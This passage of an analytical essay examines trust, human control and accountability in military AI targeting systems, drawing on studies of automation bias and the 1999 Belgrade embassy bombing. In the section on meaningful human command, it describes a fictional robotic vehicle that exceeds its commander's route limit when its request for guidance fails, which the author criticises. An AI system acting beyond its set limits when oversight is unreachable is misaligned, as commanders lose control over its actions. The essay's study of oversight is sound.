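Suppose the program nominates 100 buildings in open country, where 98 of its nominations are correct, and 100 in dense towns, where 82 are. Its overall accuracy is 90%. If a wrong strike is again twenty times as bad as a correct one is good, an officer needs to be more than 95% confident to strike. An officer who applies the 90% average to every nomination therefore strikes nothing and gains nothing. A colleague who knows how accurate the program is in each setting strikes only the buildings in open country and gains 98V − 40V, or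 58V. Striking all the nominated buildings in the towns would have produced a net loss of 278V.

### How armed forces try to build it

According to Lee and See, people base their trust on what the automation does, how it works and why its designers built it. Tests mainly show what it does. Lee and See tell designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust, and to show users how past performance varied with the situation. They suggest that a simpler, less capable system may sometimes be better if people can more easily judge when to rely on it.

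Training should give operators realistic expectations based on test results. Lee and See cite research in which training helped air traffic controllers adjust their trust to how reliable their decision aids were in different situations. In another study, pilots divided their attention better between a prediction tool and the raw data when they knew the tool was imperfect. Defense One (2026) reported that West Point, the American military academy, aims for what its researchers call "justified confidence".

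A confidence score can guide the officer case by case. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, a display used brightness to show how reliable each source was, and people gave more weight to the reliable ones. But the score may be wrong. Balis and O'Neill cite a news report about a US Air Force targeting program that put its success rate at 90% when the real figure was closer to 25%.

Experience also shapes trust, though not always in proportion to performance. Lee and See found that people tend to judge a system by its worst behaviour. A small fault with unpredictable effects can lower their trust more than a large, constant one. If a system starts out unreliable, people still distrust it after it improves. They may also stop using it and so never see the improvement. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, accordingly rejects the idea that design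 and testing can build trust into a system, and argues that each important kind of trust takes further deliberate work.

An army also needs to find out whether its soldiers' trust in a system matches the system's performance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used the same measure, how often people follow a system's advice, for both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about lawyers' use of AI, separates how often people accept correct output from how often they catch incorrect output. An officer ordered to forward every nomination would score 100% for accepting correct nominations and zero for catching incorrect ones.

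The US Army has tried to measure soldiers' trust in AI and autonomous machines with questionnaires. For *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top wargame to live exercises with armed drones and four-legged robots. At some events, soldiers filled in questionnaires before and after training, and again after using the machines. One exercise ended when all three drones had broken, which gave the soldiers some evidence on which to base their trust. Answers from three of the events did not fit together as the researchers would expect from a measure of trust, and they concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not measure trust clearly.

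### When the battlefield differs from the test

Trust that matches test results is useful only if the results carry over to the battlefield. A Department of Defense (2025) guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems gives several reasons the results may not carry over. AI models' output can be unpredictable and sensitive to small changes in input, and it depends in complex ways on the training data. Developers also change the systems often, so the version that soldiers use may not be the one that passed the test.

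Callahan (2025), in *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, gives the example of a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them. A model with near-perfect accuracy in a clean test might fail there. Callahan works for Scale AI, a company with a commercial interest in military AI, but his recommendations are sensible. He wants testers to build a library of the most ambiguous situations, and "red teams" to try to fool the system into breaking the laws of war. Operators would then get a guide to the system's weaknesses. Testing would continue after the military starts using the system, because enemies change their tactics.

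A program's flags can be less reliable in the field than in the test, even if its error rates stay the same, because real targets may be rarer there. Suppose half the buildings in the test were headquarters, and the program flagged 97% of those and 3% of the others, so about 97% of its flags were correct. In a real district with 1,000 buildings, of which 20 are headquarters, it would flag about 19 headquarters and 29 other buildings. Only about 40% of its flags would be correct, so an officer who relied on the test results would trust them far too much.

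Feedback could correct the officer, but war provides little of it. Balis and O'Neill contrast armies with financial firms, whose trades constantly show whether an algorithm works. Armies meet their enemies only sporadically, and the effects of a decision may take a long time to appear and have several causes. The rubble of a building may not show what it was used for, and if the officer refuses a nomination, she may never learn whether she was right. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) warns that people who keep accepting polished output without comparing it with later evidence may become worse at evaluating it.

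### Trust beyond the operator

Balis and O'Neill argue that military AI needs the trust of commanders, political leaders and the public as well as operators. They also say that more human oversight will not prevent accidental or deliberate misuse. In their scheme, a force needs an appropriate level of trust in five things: the purpose for which it uses the AI, the data, the way the system processes the data, the output, and the organisation that uses the system. They multiply the five together, so zero trust in any one makes the total zero.

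Several of these things have little to do with the algorithm. An enemy can feed false data to a sound program. A commander who dislikes an intelligence report can demand new intelligence to support what he already believes, as some have done with human sources. When the French Army introduced machines to pack parachutes, its parachute regiments lost confidence in the packing. The army helped restore it by making the machine's supervisor jump with a randomly chosen parachute that the machine had packed. The soldiers could regain confidence without understanding the machine any better, because someone who did understand it was risking his life on its work.

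Well-placed trust does not prevent misuse either. A general can trust the program exactly as much as its record justifies and still use it against people he has no right to attack. Balis and O'Neill accept that human oversight may sometimes be the only protection against biased or inscrutable systems. They also want forces to keep checking that a system remains trustworthy rather than "trust and forget", much as aviation does under its concept of continuing airworthiness. Such checking is a kind of oversight, so they seem to object mainly to oversight that covers only the technology.

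### The handler and the dog

Wood proposes that soldiers treat an opaque AI system somewhat as a handler treats a combat assault dog. Nobody can see into the dog's mind, and it may disobey, but its handler knows from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. In Wood's view, this familiarity matters more than transparency. Pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, even though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do.

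The handler's work begins while engineers are still training the system. She needs to know what data it learns from, what mistakes it makes and how the engineers correct them, and she should try to trick or break it herself. In the field, she must recognise the conditions in which it tends to fail, and remember that nobody can be sure how it will behave in a new environment. An officer may order her to carry out a task with the system, but she must judge whether using it would be lawful, and halt the strike if it would put civilians at too much risk. Afterwards she helps find out what went wrong and has a say in any retraining. She is also responsible for what the system does, as a dog's handler is for the dog.

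Wood acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Armies can network AI systems, so one failure may spread across many weapons. Poisoned data and electronic warfare can cause such failures. Handlers may also become too attached to their machines. He cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. One of his suggestions is to pair handlers with a program, which survives when the machine carrying it is destroyed.

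A bigger difficulty is that Wood wants handlers to use their gut feelings as a quick check when they have no time for anything else. A frightened dog shows signs of fear, but a program that has mistaken a clinic for a headquarters may display the same 97% confidence as when it is right. Engineers can also replace the model overnight, leaving the handler with experience of a different system. Wood notes that familiarity may not translate directly into accurate prediction, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. To tell whether a handler is skilled or merely confident, an army would have to record how often the handler's hunches were right.

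### Trust without the power to refuse

Defenders of meaningful human control can object that trust is only a state of mind, and that an officer whose trust perfectly matches a system's performance may still have no power to refuse a strike. Lee and See acknowledge that lack of time and other factors can keep people from acting on their trust. They also recommend giving automation final authority over some time-critical decisions. If an army followed that advice, its operators could all have perfectly calibrated trust and still be unable to stop an attack.

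One reply is that a veto is of little use to someone who doesn't know when to use it, as the Vincennes case illustrates. Another is that calibrated trust can be part of a larger design. In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, Chiou and Lee think complete control is unattainable in open-ended environments, but they doubt that giving people information to calibrate their trust is enough. They want machines to have "responsivity", the ability to anticipate what people need and respond usefully in varied situations. A responsive program might warn the officer on the spot that it has little data from this district, so the warning isn't only in a manual. Chiou and Lee were still developing a way to measure responsivity.

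These replies are reasonable, but much of the objection still holds. A warning helps the officer only if she can act on it. Wood's handler can halt a strike because someone has given her the right to do so, and she needs enough time to use it. Calibrated trust would help her use her veto well, but it would not give her the veto.

### One building and the average

The other objection, familiar from nuclear early warning, is that an average gives little information about a single case. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) observes that research on trust mainly explains how people come to trust algorithms, and does not show them how to judge whether to rely on a specific recommendation.

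The officer's other sources have the same limitation. An analyst makes mistakes at some rate, and so does the officer when she watches the drone video herself. The best she can do is find the record for the most similar cases, then look for evidence about this building that did not come from the program.

Testing narrower groups of cases takes many more trials. To be 95% confident that the program is right at least 95% of the time in one set of conditions, testers need 59 trials in a row without a mistake. Four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather and two kinds of camouflage make 24 combinations, which require 1,416 trials. Testers might have to repeat them after each major change to the software. Even then, a new case may not resemble anything they tested, for example if a clinic moved into the building last night.

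*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) cites a warning from John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. The officer who planned to spend two minutes on each dependable nomination may hardly look after a few hundred correct ones. Lee and See describe a possible remedy. In a flight simulation, people who took over an automated monitoring task for ten minutes became substantially better at spotting later failures. Commanders could similarly make the officer assess some buildings without seeing the program's answer.

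Pfaff, who works at the US Army War College, also argues that tested reliability is a suitable measure for only some kinds of output. Soldiers can in principle check whether a program has identified a vehicle correctly, and engineers can retrain it if it hasn't. Plans and predictions of an enemy's intentions are harder to judge by results, because a plan that fails may still have been the best one available, and one that succeeds may have rested on a spurious correlation. For these, he proposes asking whether the whole arrangement of people and machines fits a particular mission, environment and time. Commanders would keep reviewing whether it presents the relevant information, produces plausible explanations and adapts to feedback.

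The gap is real, because a test score for recognising headquarters doesn't measure whether destroying one will delay an offensive. But fit is much harder to measure than accuracy, and Pfaff's standard for success is loose. He compares the arrangement to a predator, which needs to catch only enough prey to survive. An army might win a campaign by that standard, but meeting it gives the officer no reason to think she is right about a particular building.

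## The case that authority lies in command and procedure

Some writers think commanders and their staff have made most of the decision before the two-storey building appears on the officer's screen. By then, they have chosen the aims of the campaign, written the rules of engagement, picked the program's data, set the approval threshold and decided how many people will review the output. These writers therefore think that supporters of meaningful human control, who want the officer to have a real veto, and supporters of calibrated trust, who want her to know when to use it, concentrate on the wrong moment.

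The approval threshold shows how much these earlier choices matter. Suppose the program scores 1,000 buildings, of which 60 score above 95% and 200 score above 83%. An officer who refuses one nomination in ten lets 54 strikes go ahead under the higher threshold and 180 under the lower one, so a commander who lowers the threshold adds 126 strikes without looking at any of the buildings. To get back to 54, the officer would have to refuse 146 of the 200 nominations, or almost three in four.

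### A pilot who never sees the target

*Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post by Merel Ekelhof on the ICRC's blog, describes an ordinary mission. Ekelhof studied targeting through military exercises and conversations with more than 50 practitioners. In the example, an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the civilian harm, a recommended type of bomb and an exact aim point. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already checked and approved the target.

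The pilot flies to an area from which the bomb can reach the compound. A computer suggests the best moment for release, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot will probably never see the compound because of the cloud. If the staff expect little civilian harm, the pilot may not need to ask for permission before releasing the bomb. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or analyse whether the strike is lawful.

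Considered alone, the pilot resembles the person who fires a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. Ekelhof thinks you could argue either way about whether the pilot has meaningful control, and that this may be the wrong question. She would ask how the military organisation ensures control over the important decisions. She describes control as "distributed" among people who work in different phases of the targeting cycle, some of whom approve a target before anyone has considered which weapon to use. Ekelhof (2019) developed the argument in a journal article, *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*.

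The example counts against the strict view that the person who releases a weapon must personally judge the target. A lot of ordinary bombing fails that test, and did long before anyone used AI. The example is no problem for more moderate defenders of meaningful human control, such as Roff or Horowitz and Scharre, who seem to disagree with Ekelhof mainly about emphasis.

Lena Trabucco, in the Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control Anyway?*, extends the argument back to the weapon's design. She imagines a drone that finds enemy forces in a vehicle and predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operator is still thinking when the drone fires and kills six civilians. The public asks whether the operator had control, but Trabucco also asks about the developers who set the limits of the drone's behaviour and the planner who allowed it to strike by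 itself in remote areas. The planner could have restricted it to the open sea or an uninhabited desert. She does not claim that control at all these stages would be enough.

Spreading control over many people might not be enough, because facts can change after people have checked them. For example, families may take shelter in a compound after lawyers have approved it as a target, and a pilot above the clouds cannot see them. Spreading control works best for facts that stay the same until the bomb lands. For facts that could change, someone has to keep watching the target and be able to reach the pilot.

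### From control to command

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the term "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". They take control to mean direct oversight by a person who can intervene. Such oversight requires a radio link that an enemy can jam, and it slows down machines that armies buy for their speed. It also fits badly with how armies assign responsibility, which is through command. Hepworth and colleagues would build instead on mission command, a practice with Prussian origins in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them work out how.

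The commander would have to state the purpose and desired end state in advance, rank the priorities, set constraints and limits on risk, and say which events the machine must report. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional robotic vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander picks one of three routes and orders the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report if its risk of detection rises above normal limits, and send a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time.

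Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, had introduced the phrase with a different model in mind, the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide. Devitt suggests that commanders write an "advance control directive" for an autonomous system while they still have time to think. They would first work through scenarios in simulations that slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones until people can follow them. The directive would describe the system and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, its permitted missions, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and tolerance for risk. It would also separate the manufacturer's responsibilities from the commander's, and cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records to keep.

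Both proposals are mainly about machines that act by themselves, but Hepworth and colleagues want theirs to cover all military AI. A directive might allow the program that nominated the building to nominate headquarters but not bridges, and only in districts where testers have measured its accuracy. Each nomination might expire after six hours without fresh video. The case might go to a brigade commander if any civilian death is expected.

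Devitt acknowledges the weakness of her model. Plenty of evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. She replies that commanders can limit a machine to a few functions, and that it cannot change its mind about the agreement. Limiting its functions should help, but sticking to the agreement is no use in a situation the agreement doesn't cover.

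The story of the robotic vehicle has the opposite problem. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7% to the journey, above the 5% limit. The vehicle's request for guidance fails to get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves this when it is partway along. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, and it was probably the right choice for a wounded soldier. But the vehicle exceeded its limit as soon as nobody could enforce it. A commander who sets limits on strikes would also need to specify what the system does when it cannot reach anyone, and the safest default is usually to hold fire.

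### Whoever writes the menu

An officer can only choose among the options she knows about. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?*, a policy journal essay, argues from this that a person who controls an action but not the reasoning behind it cannot call the decision her own. A system that controls how many options she sees, and of what kinds, can steer her towards one she would not have reached independently, often without her noticing. The essay concludes that "losing control over choice architecture means losing control over reasoning itself". Choice architecture is the way the options are arranged for the person choosing.

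Suppose the program offers the officer three ways to destroy the building: a large bomb tonight, a small bomb tonight, or a small bomb at dawn. She picks the small bomb at dawn because she expects fewer people in the street then, and feels she has made a careful decision. She might have preferred to wait two days and attack the enemy staff on the road out of town, but that wasn't on the list. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, say that early military systems for surveillance and reconnaissance have narrowed the options people perceive before any human review begins. Project Ploughshares' *The Autonomous Conductor?* warns that commanders may eventually be in charge in name only.

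The essay's conclusion is too strong. Human staff have always drawn up lists of options for generals, and few people would say that generals therefore lost control of their own reasoning. A general can ask the staff what they left out, and the essay accepts that oversight is plausible when people have information independent of the machine's. It seems right to conclude only that whoever draws up the options holds some of the authority over the strike. That includes whoever designs the screen and chooses its default settings.

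Someone outside the armed forces may decide which options a commander sees. Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, point out that a commercial supplier can change what a military model will do by updating it, adding refusals or withdrawing access. Their main example is the public dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A supplier's refusal could prevent an atrocity as well as a legitimate operation. Wei and Shu object to the state's dependence on the supplier in either case, and want the state to be able to replace any model without losing its own rules, records and approval steps.

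### Four properties of a procedure

Like DiNapoli, Wei and Shu find the phrase "human in the loop" too thin. They say that a system which preserves human authority needs at least four properties:

1. **Contestability:** authorised people can reject or override an output without disrupting the rest of the work.
2. **Traceability:** they can see which model, version, data and rules shaped it.
3. **Escalation:** ambiguous or high-consequence cases automatically go to more senior people.
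4. **Non-self-execution:** no output can directly trigger an attack or other serious action.

On the morning after the enemy staff moved out of the building and a clinic moved in, the program still scores it at 97%. In a procedure with all four properties, the officer sees the program's version and the date of each source, and notices that the newest video is from the previous afternoon. She contests the nomination and moves on to the next one, and nobody has to find a replacement target. The command's rules send every building on a residential street to the brigade commander, whatever its score, so he receives the case with her note attached. He orders a new drone flight, sees stretchers and refuses the strike. If he had been asleep, there would have been no strike, because the software cannot order an attack. Staff then search the records and find eleven other nominations that rely on equally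 old video.

Without the four properties, the officer sees a pin on a map and "97%", with no dates, so she has no particular reason to doubt the nomination. If she rejects it anyway, she has to fill the gap in the strike plan before the aircraft take off. No rule sends the case to anyone else. After ten minutes without an answer, the software passes the coordinates to an armed drone, which destroys the clinic. Investigators later find her name in the log but no record of which video the program used.

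Wei and Shu offer their design as a concept and have not tested it. The example also shows two gaps. A case may not look ambiguous when the program is wrong but 97% confident, so in the good procedure the building went to the brigade commander because of the rule about residential streets. The four properties also don't guarantee enough time. An officer with twenty seconds per nomination could have all four and still approve the clinic because she ran out of time before checking the dates.

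### Held by everyone, exercised by no one

If control is spread over dozens of people, each may assume that someone else is exercising it. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) calls the general worry a "responsibility gap", in which people and machines share a task in ways that obscure who is responsible. Hepworth and colleagues reply that human decisions always lead up to the use of a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. They are right, but everyone in that chain can do their part and still miss a mistake.

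On 7 May 1999, an American B-2 bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The attack killed three people and injured 20, according to news reports cited by DVIDS, a US military news service. Embassies were on a no-strike list. CIA director George Tenet explained the mistake to Congress in the *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav military supply agency, about 300 metres away. An intelligence officer had only its street address and worked out its position with a land navigation method too imprecise for bombing.

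CIA staff reviewed the nomination at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had located the building. In Tenet's words, the error "took on the mantle of fact". Reviewers at the military's European headquarters and the Joint Staff saw no warning in the file, so they assumed the location was right. They checked its coordinates against a database entry that came from the same work, so the check was circular. The databases still placed the embassy at its old address, about four miles away, although some American officials had visited the new one.

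One intelligence officer did have doubts. He had heard of the nomination by chance, and three days before the bombing he told an officer in Naples that he thought the headquarters was a block away from the nominated building. He found more evidence that evening but could not pass it on before leaving for training. When he returned on 7 May, he learned the target was on that night's list. He called Naples again, but the bomber was already on its way, and the people he reached thought he meant the building was still a legitimate target. His warning never reached the senior managers who might have stopped the strike.

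Adding reviewers may not help. Suppose a reviewer catches half of all errors when she knows no one else is checking. Five equally careful reviewers working independently would together miss about 3%. But if each relaxes because four others are checking, and catches only one error in ten, the five together would miss about 59%, more than the 50% that one careful reviewer would miss. If they all consult the same outdated database, they will also all miss its errors.

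The natural reply is to assign the duties. Rules could require whoever locates a target to state their method and how confident they are in it, and require a reviewer to use at least one source that the first person did not. A named commander could be required to stay reachable until the bomb is released and to suspend the strike if anyone raises a serious doubt. Devitt suggests that, as a general rule, a senior commander should understand the directive for each system under their command and accept ultimate responsibility for using it. After Belgrade, the American government assigned some duties of this kind. Intelligence agencies set up rapid updates for critical databases, and officials were to report whenever a foreign embassy moved.

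*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms for disaster response, warns that without such assignments, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the machine. Records help prevent this. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) argues that an audit trail provides evidence for holding a commander to account and does not absolve the commander. It adds that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that software may keep a better record of which options people rejected.

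The reply works only if people have the means to carry out their duties. Longo cautions that requirements for transparency and traceability may "merely demonstrate control on paper". Tenet told Congress that database work was often the first thing cut when resources were tight. An army could make an analyst responsible for recording every clinic that moves, then give her so many other tasks that she never updates the list. After a wrong strike, investigators would know whose duty it was to update the list, but whoever set her workload was the one who could have prevented the mistake.

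## Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

An officer's veto, a handler's judgement and a rule that sends difficult cases to a brigade commander help only if somebody notices when the program is wrong. Advocates of calibrated trust expect trained users, who know where a system tends to fail, to notice often enough. Critics such as Amoroso and colleagues expect hurried officers to approve whatever is on the screen. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues point out in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that both sides assume soldiers will pay attention to the software at all.

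Since 2022, researchers have tested these expectations on civilians, cadets and soldiers. People rarely followed bad advice in some experiments but followed it most of the time in others. Much of the difference seems to come from whether they had any other information on which to base their decision.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the biggest of these experiments, a 2022 survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. People learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could keep their answer or change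 it. Some read that this adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and others that it was still in training. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the least background changed their answer in 20% of the rounds with AI advice. The rate rose to 25% for people with a modest background and fell to 16% for those with the most. For familiarity alone, such as having heard about AI from friends or the news, the rate rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how much they understand. If they are right, giving officers only an afternoon's briefing on AI might make them easier to mislead than giving them no briefing.

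Horowitz and Kahn's evidence for a curve is better than their evidence that its peak represents overreliance. They measured how often people changed their answers, whether or not the advice was right. They describe the least knowledgeable people as somewhat averse to AI and the most knowledgeable as relying on it about the right amount, yet the most knowledgeable changed their answers even less often than the least knowledgeable. People averaged only 2.65 correct answers on five practice questions, when guessing would give 2.5. Someone doing little better than guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser that has supposedly passed extensive tests.

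### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 West Point cadets recruited from a compulsory course in international relations. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. This time they also counted mistakes, but only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could check the aircraft against a guide.

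Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds (20 of 516), and civilians in 9.0% (143 of 1,592). These rates count all rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right. Dividing the mistakes by half as many rounds gives 7.8% for cadets and 18.0% for civilians. Kahn and colleagues report similar rates from a statistical model of only the rounds with wrong advice, which adjusts for differences between the people in the two samples. The model's estimates are 8.3% for cadets (95% interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%), so the gap is unlikely to be chance.

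Even the higher rates probably understate how easily people gave up a right answer. Wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right, since otherwise it agrees with a mistake they have already made. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If their first answers in the later rounds were about as accurate, cadets abandoned a right answer roughly 10% of the time when the AI contradicted it, and civilians roughly 35%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

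Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, which is not a significant difference. They conclude that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them more willing to accept good advice. This conclusion may be flawed, because the 516 cadet rounds they analysed seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and about 44% of rounds came with AI advice, so there were about 520 easier rounds with advice of any kind.

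If the advice was correct in about 258 of those rounds, the cadets "rejected" it in 229, or 89%. For all of these to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to be wrong almost nine times in ten, on an easy question with two answers. It is much more likely that in most of these rounds they had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in the first answer. The 44% is therefore poor evidence that cadets turn down good advice.

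### Similar trust, different reliance

Although the cadets and civilians had similar average trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1), the cadets changed their answers much less often. Kahn and colleagues report switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in their summary statistics, and 6.5% and 11.6% in their main comparison. In both sets of figures, cadets switched only about three-fifths as often as civilians.

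Cadets and civilians had similar averages but different opinions. Cadets were more likely than civilians to find AI exciting and beneficial, but also more likely to call it dangerous. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while more civilians agreed than disagreed. An army that wants to predict whether its officers will follow a program may learn more from asking them how accurate they think the program is than from a general trust score.

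It is less clear why the cadets did better. They were more skilled at the task, so they had less reason to take advice, but the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores. It also remained after they adjusted for trust in AI, AI background, age and sex, none of which significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice. These results weaken their suggestion that West Point's teaching about AI may be responsible, although a linear model could miss a curved relationship like the one in the 2022 survey. Military training might have made the cadets more careful, or West Point might select careful people. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference.

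Cadets paid attention to whether an adviser had been tested. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that it was extensively tested and in 4.6% when they read that it was still in training, while for civilians the rates were almost the same (11.7% and 11.4%). Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of justified confidence, but the information about testing was worthless in this experiment because the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Cadets who respond to test reports might be especially easy to mislead with an inflated one, like the Air Force's figure for its targeting program.

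### Advice about whether to kill

People were far easier to sway in two experiments reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants played the operator of an armed drone, and the researchers reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight greyscale pictures of places, one at a time, for 0.65 seconds each. Each picture had a symbol marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had shown. A robot gave its opinion, and then they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

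The robot gave random opinions, agreeing with participants half the time regardless of who was right. It had introduced itself as fallible, but nobody told the participants that its advice was useless, and they never learned whether their answers were correct.

In the first experiment, with 135 people from a university, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the rounds in which the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% at first to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, participants reversed 67.3% of their identifications when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance. They changed their decisions about firing the missile about as often.

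Making the robot more human had little influence on how often people gave way. They did so in 65.1% of disagreements even when it was just a machine with a camera that displayed its opinion as text. Their own confidence mattered more. In the second experiment, those who stood firm had rated their confidence at 67 out of 100 on average, compared with 50 for those who gave way. Participants were also less willing to change their answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which suggests that they took the killing seriously.

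These rates are much higher than the cadets' 8.3%, but Holbrook and colleagues counted only disagreements, whereas the cadets' rate includes rounds in which the AI repeated the cadet's own mistake. The rough estimates of 10% for cadets and 35% for civilians are a fairer comparison, and they are still much lower than Holbrook's rates.

Differences in evidence probably explain much of the remaining gap. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could compare what they had seen with a guide. In the drone task, the symbol had vanished and they had only a shaky memory of it. They rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. Deferring is reasonable if you think your partner is better than you and you can't check. It was a mistake here only because the robot was useless, which the participants had almost no way to discover.

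An officer who sees a building only through the program's summary is in much the same position as the participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment, especially if nobody tells her what the last strike hit. However, Holbrook and colleagues warn that their task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets, and they want military personnel to be tested on a realistic one.

### Soldiers who ignore or distrust the machine

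In an Australian experiment in August and September 2024, 81 trainee officers watched video clips while acting as gunners protecting a patrol. In each clip a stranger produced either a weapon or a harmless object, such as a phone or a camera, and the trainee clicked to shoot or held fire. Some clips had labels like those that image-recognition software puts on a screen, and some of these labels were wrong. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports that the labels made no statistically significant difference to whether trainees chose correctly. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear, so they blurred and darkened them for the last 27 trainees, but the labels still made no significant difference.

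Trainees ignored the wrong labels, but they seem to have also ignored the right ones, which could have helped them. In the clearer clips with wrong labels, the researchers estimate that trainees chose correctly 94% of the time when a man in military clothing produced a rifle, but only 32% of the time when he produced an oddly shaped camera, so they usually shot the man with the camera. Right labels did not significantly improve the trainees' choices.

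Dobos and colleagues, who report the same experiment, suggest that people prefer what they can see for themselves. The trainees were watching the man as they decided, whereas the drone operators had to rely on memory. This explanation fits both results better than another of their suggestions, that the trainees may have ignored the labels because they knew some would be wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because the robot in the drone experiments had also said it could be wrong, and most people still deferred to it.

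The Australian experiment was also too small to rule out a substantial effect. In one set of blurred clips, trainees' estimated accuracy was 87% with wrong labels and 70% with no labels, but even this 17-point gap was not statistically significant.

A much larger study tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, using a replica of a decision-support system used in targeting (abstract reproduced in Schneier, 2026, *AI for Military Support*). One of the researchers, Shereshevsky (2026), reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software. This preference was strongest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no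 evidence of automation bias.

Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume, without evidence, that officers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations. The complaint is fair, and the study is the best evidence so far against the assumption. But it compares how people treat two sources of information and doesn't test whether they notice errors. Suppose soldiers approve 80% of the strikes analysts recommend and 70% of those the program recommends. They are more sceptical of the program, but if only half of its recommendations are sound, they still approve far too many. Likewise, removing the gap is an improvement only if the program deserves as much trust as the analysts. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

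Senior American officers also say they are selective about when they trust AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey in which officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges rated their trust in AI in nine imaginary wartime scenarios, which varied at random in nine respects. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.59 when the technology was moderately precise, 0.62 when substantially precise and 0.70 at maximum precision. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when it was under international regulation.

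These preferences are sensible and count against the idea that officers defer to machines uncritically. But Lushenko measured the trust officers reported, and no officer had to accept or reject a recommendation. The scenarios also told officers how precise the technology was and how many civilians had died. An officer looking at a new nomination doesn't know how many civilians will die, and may not know how precise the program is.

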